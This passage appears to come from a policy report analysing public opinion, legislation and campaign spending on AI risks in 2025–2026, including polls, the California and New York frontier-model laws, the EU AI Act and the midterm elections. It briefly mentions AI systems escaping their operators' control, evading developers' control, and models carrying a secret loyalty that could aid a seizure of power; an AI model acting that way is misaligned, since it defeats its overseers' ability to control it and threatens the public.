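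In the Chapman survey, 46 percent of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or frightened people may avoid it. Either way, wider use of chatbots won't necessarily spread concern. Experiencing AI's effects, such as a layoff in the family or a new graduate who can't find work, is more likely to make people concerned, as the evidence on personal experience in the previous section also suggests.

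Slow exposure explains the polls on jobs better than the incidents do. It also fits the lack of change in the polling on loss of control, because ordinary people have had almost no direct experience of an AI system escaping its operators. But that result is weak evidence, because the wording of the question makes it very insensitive to changes in opinion. The polls rule out a sudden rise in the number of people who believe in the danger, but not the possibility that existing believers became more frightened, or that the next incident will affect people more because they remember this one.

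### How the theories did

Birkland's theory fits the response of leaders better. Within three months of the attack, company heads had called for a slower pace, and six AI developers had agreed with Trump on voluntary safety principles, including the use of independent auditors. The agreement set no penalty for breaking it, but the administration had still felt some need to respond to warnings it disliked. More than half of voters thought that neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

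Kingdon's theory explains why the response was so weak. The problem had emerged and specialists had plenty of proposals, but the president opposed a slowdown and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Neither party had a clear electoral reason to take up the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge on handling AI in a September *New York Times*/Siena poll. Polling by AP-NORC and ABC soon afterwards gave Democrats a small edge.

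In the midterms, Democrats won control of Congress, and candidates who had campaigned against data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). If this is a policy window, it opened mainly because of local complaints and the cost of living. In Kingdon's account, advocates often attach their own solution to whatever problem has the public's attention, so people who want controls on dangerous models may now get a hearing in a debate that started over electricity bills.

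It is too early to tell whether public opinion on AI will follow Downs's cycle. The third stage begins when people learn what they would have to give up for a solution, and few pollsters have told respondents what that would be. In September, 73 percent said safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 percent said the opposite. If support for a slowdown drops in 2027 as companies and the White House warn of lost jobs and a Chinese lead, opinion will have followed the cycle.

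### Ozone and climate

The response to ozone depletion shows that a visible danger can help move governments to act. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required deep cuts in the main CFCs. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

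The ozone hole may have mattered less as a focusing event than the story suggests. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators set it aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. Governments had agreed on a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before the British paper. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so its companies were partly used to doing without them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. In Kingdon's terms, the policy and the politics were nearly ready when the hole made the problem vivid.

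Climate change also had a dramatic moment in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee during a severe heatwave and drought that global warming had begun. His testimony made front pages. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992, but it contained no binding cuts. In 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that put new limits on rich countries without also limiting developing ones. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. By then, global emissions had kept rising and the American parties had moved far apart on the issue.

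So the Senate was unanimous about both problems, but in opposite directions. The remedies can explain the difference. A fairly small industry made CFCs, and most people barely noticed when the gas in their refrigerator changed. Fossil fuels ran nearly the whole economy, so cutting them threatened to eliminate jobs, raise fuel prices and slow the growth of poorer countries. Visibility can't explain the difference, since by 1997 the public had heard a lot about global warming.

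AI differs from both in ways that make the comparison shaky:

- Scientists could measure ozone and temperature with instruments. No instrument measures how close an AI system is to escaping control, and companies run many of the tests themselves.
- A CFC molecule does the same damage today as it did in 1974, whereas AI models change every few months, so a limit that makes sense when governments sign a treaty may soon be out of date.
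- No army needed CFCs to defeat a rival. Several governments think they need AI for exactly that.
- Greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades or longer after people stop emitting them. A company can switch off a dangerous model in minutes, as long as nobody has copied it.

The last difference favours action on AI, and so does the small number of companies that can build the most advanced models. In that respect, the AI industry is closer to the CFC makers than to the world's coal mines and car drivers. But DuPont could earn money from a replacement for CFCs, and nobody has a replacement for highly capable AI that would earn its makers as much.

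Remedies for AI risks can resemble either ozone or climate change. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is closer to ozone, because the burden falls on a limited number of suppliers and customers can still get what they need. An international slowdown is closer to climate change, because countries would have to give up something they value for a benefit that depends on their rivals doing the same. Even after another incident like the one in July, they would still have to agree on who slows down first.

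## Which risks have produced laws, and why agreement often does not

To pass a law, legislators must agree on a text, decide who will bear the cost and win a majority vote. An enacted law is therefore better evidence of agreement on a remedy than a poll. The table groups the main AI laws by the risk each comes closest to addressing.

| Closest risk | Law | Date | Vote | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
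| Epistemic degradation (fake images) | TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | signed 19 May 2025 | House 409–2, Senate unanimous | Platforms must remove intimate images, real or AI-made, within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent |
| Epistemic degradation (fake images) | Amendment to the EU AI Act | applies from 2 December 2026 | Parliament and Council both approved | No AI systems for making such images or child sexual abuse material |
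| Value corruption (companion chatbots) | SB 243, California | signed 13 October 2025 | Assembly 59–1, Senate 33–3 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI and respond safely to talk of suicide |
| Value corruption (companion chatbots) | Rules on human-like AI services, China | in force 15 July 2026 | none, as regulators issued them | Providers must guard against emotional dependence |
| Misuse and loss of control | SB 53, California | signed 29 September 2025 | Senate 29–8 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
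| Misuse and loss of control | RAISE Act, New York | signed December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Similar to California's |
| Misuse and loss of control | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | in force since 2 August 2025 | Parliament 523–46, 49 abstentions | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| Concentration of power | none aimed directly at it | – | – | – |

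Illinois has since become the third American state with a law on frontier models.

The vote on fake intimate images was the closest to unanimous, which fits the polling on deepfakes. The votes on frontier models were less one-sided, but the margins were still large. California's vote is weak evidence of agreement between parties, because Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in the state Senate. New York's vote is stronger evidence. Republicans held 22 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 of them must have voted for the bill.

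A legislator who worries only about terrorists using AI and one who worries only about AI escaping human control can both vote for the frontier laws, because the laws cover both risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident can involve a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

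Laws that address AI's threat to truth mostly deal with fakes. More than half of US states restrict deepfakes in election campaigns, though a federal judge struck down two of California's laws in 2025, one of them on free-speech grounds. The EU requires labels on deepfakes. Its code of practice for general-purpose models also lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must examine, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to covering the kind of machine persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

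### Power and values

No law in the table is designed to stop a small group from using AI to take lasting power. The closest international text is probably the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join are expected to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence, but each government chooses how, and none has to apply the convention to national security. The EU AI Act bans some tools of state control, such as "social scoring" of citizens, but it exempts military and national security uses, which Forethought's coup scenarios mostly involve.

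SB 53 helps indirectly by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks and by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their risk assessments of models they use only internally. An official reading those summaries might learn that one company was far ahead of the others. But the law's definition of catastrophe doesn't include a seizure of power, so a company could comply fully without considering whether its models had a secret loyalty.

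On values, the EU AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban would cover a chatbot that tricks a lonely man into giving away his savings, but not the adviser in the first invented town, which deceived nobody and whose users were pleased with the results. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. This rule addresses long sessions, whether or not they affect children's values.

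China's internet regulator went further in a draft rule published in December 2025. It told providers not to make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also called for training data that reflects "core socialist values". The Chinese government can regulate value change more directly than most governments because it claims the authority to say which values are correct. A democracy that wanted to copy the rule would first have to agree on a replacement for "core socialist values". The result might also come closer to locking in people's values than to protecting them from corruption.

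### Why counting laws misleads

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed easily because its remedy was cheap and hardly anyone who had to comply objected. Platforms already removed fake intimate images under their own rules, and companies including Meta and Snap supported the bill. Civil liberties groups warned that people could use the 48-hour deadline to censor lawful material, but they persuaded only two members of the House. The table therefore doesn't show that legislators think fake intimate images are a bigger danger than engineered viruses.

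California provides a better test, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two bills about nearly the same dangers. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors, and would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and some prominent Democrats in Congress. The second, SB 53, is much less burdensome, mainly requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

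New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The version that passed by 58 votes to 1 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the bill much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The vote in the table therefore shows support for a stronger law than the one New York enacted.

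The EU's 2026 amendment shows the same preference. It added the ban on AI-made intimate images and postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators could agree on a prohibition that few businesses would notice and on giving businesses more time to meet the expensive rules.

A risk can also lack a strong law even when nearly everyone condemns it and the remedy is cheap. Checking orders for synthetic DNA seems to be an example. A 2024 US framework applied only to buyers with federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Few voters have heard of DNA synthesis, so legislators who neglect it face no political consequences.

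### What American voters want from Washington

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, although support for one has looked strong for some time. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, 40 percent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent said it was very urgent. Eighty percent, including 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats, said protecting the public interest mattered more than promoting innovation.

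These figures pass the 75 percent mark that De Sio and Franklin associate with a shared goal. But the same voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act alone. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. An international agreement on frontier AI would therefore start out as a partisan issue, even though voters in both parties share the concern behind it.

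Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In December 2025, Fox News asked a similar sample to choose one overseer for AI.

| Who should regulate AI | Share of voters |
| --- | --- |
| The technology industry itself | 28% |
| State governments | 26% |
| Congress | 24% |
| The president | 11% |
| Nobody | about 10% |

Together, the three public bodies get 61 percent for government regulation, but no single body gets half of that. The question exaggerates the division, because someone who picked the states might accept Congress as a second choice. When the May poll let people assign responsibility to several bodies at once, 54 percent gave a great deal of it to the industry, 51 percent to the federal government and 39 percent to the states. Even then, only a bare majority wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for something that more than three-quarters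 thought it should urgently address.

Distrust probably helps explain why agreement on a risk often doesn't produce a law. Americans who think technology companies have too much power don't necessarily want to give more power to a president they dislike or a Congress they consider useless. Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed* reports that 51 percent agreed with neither party's approach to AI policy.

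In the December poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China, but Trump and many legislators think the country is in a race. Competition with China is a stronger argument against a slowdown than against incident reports or safety audits, which take little time compared with training a model. Opponents of regulation can still use it against both, because few voters know how much a given rule would delay a company.

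### Ninety-nine votes for leaving the states alone

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The vote to delete the proposed moratorium on state AI laws reflected less agreement than its margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses, then decided the exceptions were too weak and proposed deleting the whole provision. Once it was clear the moratorium would lose, even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to delete it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to it. Some opponents wanted strict AI laws, while others cared about children, musicians, or states' right to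 govern themselves.

People with different aims can easily block a bill together, since they only have to agree that it is bad. To write a federal law, the 99 senators would have had to agree on what should replace the state laws, which they never had to discuss. The vote didn't settle the dispute. Republicans tried again with the annual defence bill that autumn and failed, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

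The White House accord of 29 September 2026 reached agreement by leaving out enforcement. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that stopped cooperating would risk only bad publicity. It is still useful evidence about elites, because a president who had called warnings about AI a hoax and companies that compete fiercely all publicly accepted that someone outside a company should check its work. If Congress later makes outside audits compulsory, the signatories will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable, though they could argue that the accord makes a law unnecessary.

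### Company money

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on elections, but they don't all agree on regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants a single national framework for AI, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

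Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. About $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, went to supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but it is unclear whether the spending caused his defeat, because both sides spent money and many other factors affect primaries. Still, a legislator considering a similar bill could reasonably conclude that it might attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

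If this threat works, it works before an election, because it can discourage lawmakers from introducing a bill. Election results would not show this effect. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project described the strategy as an attempt to intimidate lawmakers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

By autumn, open support from the AI industry seemed to have become a liability. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Their biggest general-election bet was on Senator Darline Graham, who lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8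 million into her race, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

These losses don't prove that the money backfired, because Republicans lost almost everywhere that year. The network also had many victories, but it gave most of its money to candidates who were already expected to win, so the money may not have helped. Lobbying, which happens mostly out of public view, probably matters more than advertising. Legislatures passed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act with large majorities, but the industry then got much of what it wanted from two governors. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, thinks the companies' real message is "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This is an opponent's summary and is unfair to Anthropic, which supported SB 53, but it fits the history of the two stronger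 bills fairly well.

### Whether AI moved votes in the midterms

Measures of how much AI mattered in the November 2026 election range from 1 percent to 56 percent, depending on the question. In the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" or a "major" factor. In a post-election survey by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, AI was the bottom option at 1 percent, he told the panel that Mills covered. Before the vote, 3 percent had told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

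People could call several issues crucial but could name only one as the most important, so these results don't conflict. A better way to compare AI with other issues is by its rank in a poll that rates them all the same way. In a Pew Research Center poll taken before the election, 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy came first at 84 percent. AI was very important to 54 percent of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34 percent of those supporting Republicans. The parties differ much less on whether regulation is needed than on how important the issue is.

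People in Congress seem to have noticed that few votes depended on AI. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' April survey of senior congressional staff, found that 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, with almost no difference between the parties. Ninety-three percent named inflation and the cost of living. The staff might have answered differently in October, after the July attack and the peak of the campaign against data centres, but they were deciding what Congress should work on when they took the survey.

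Local results are the best evidence that people cared. Mills reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and that the law professor Nathaniel Persily said Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that dislikes such restrictions, but these are fair reasons for caution. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results can't be generalised to the whole country.

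It is much less clear whether the issue changed who won. Reason reports that Democrats who made data centres prominent in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against the centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used the issue most in difficult races. The party won Senate seats in states as different as Texas and Kansas, and CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was a referendum on Trump, with the cost of living a major grievance. Electricity bills are part of the cost of living, so anger about data centres may have added to a swing that would have happened anyway.

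None of these polls asked about bioweapons or rogue agents. They suggest that voters are more willing to accept action on AI than to demand it. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies, though almost none had voted on that basis. The political scientist V. O. Key called this kind of opinion a "permissive consensus". It leaves politicians free to act on AI or to deal with other issues first.

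### How often majorities get their way

It could be normal that public agreement on AI does not produce laws, since American majorities often fail to get the policies they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed national policy changes. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people with high incomes (the 90th percentile), recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

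Taken alone, the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page accounted for affluent people and interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while the effect for affluent people was 0.76. An effect of 0.76 means that going from the lowest to the highest level of support raises a policy's chance of adoption by about 76 percentage points. The study became famous as proof that the rich run the country.

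Critics have weakened that reading. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same policies, so it is hard to separate their influence statistically. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that middle-income people therefore often get what they want even if politicians listen only to the affluent. Omar Bashir showed the same year that the method could miss real influence by average citizens, and noted that the model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of them. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income Americans 47 percent.

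Gilens and Page also found that even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. This finding matters more for AI and doesn't depend on the dispute above. A minority can stop a bill at many points in the American system, including committees, the Senate's 60-vote threshold for most legislation and the president's veto. At that rate, a proposal with as much support as AI regulation has in the Fox polls would fail more often than succeed within four years, even without any special resistance from AI companies. The data end in 2002, and the parties have moved further apart since, so today's odds may be worse.

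*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that received more attention. This supports the view that lack of attention is a large part of why agreement often fails to produce federal law, though an issue can also get attention because politicians have started fighting over it.

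Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and some already claim a mandate. Representative Greg Casar wants the new majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", Miller and colleagues report, and Senator Ed Markey promises many subpoenas. Blaming AI billionaires may please Democrats but lose the Republicans whose votes they will need. Trump has promised to use his veto, and overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if everyone votes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act got 409 House votes with his support. Democrats also disagree about the remedy. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, has called for a national ban on new data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, opposes a ban and told Mills' panel that his side has no "robust policy response" yet to workers' fears about their jobs.
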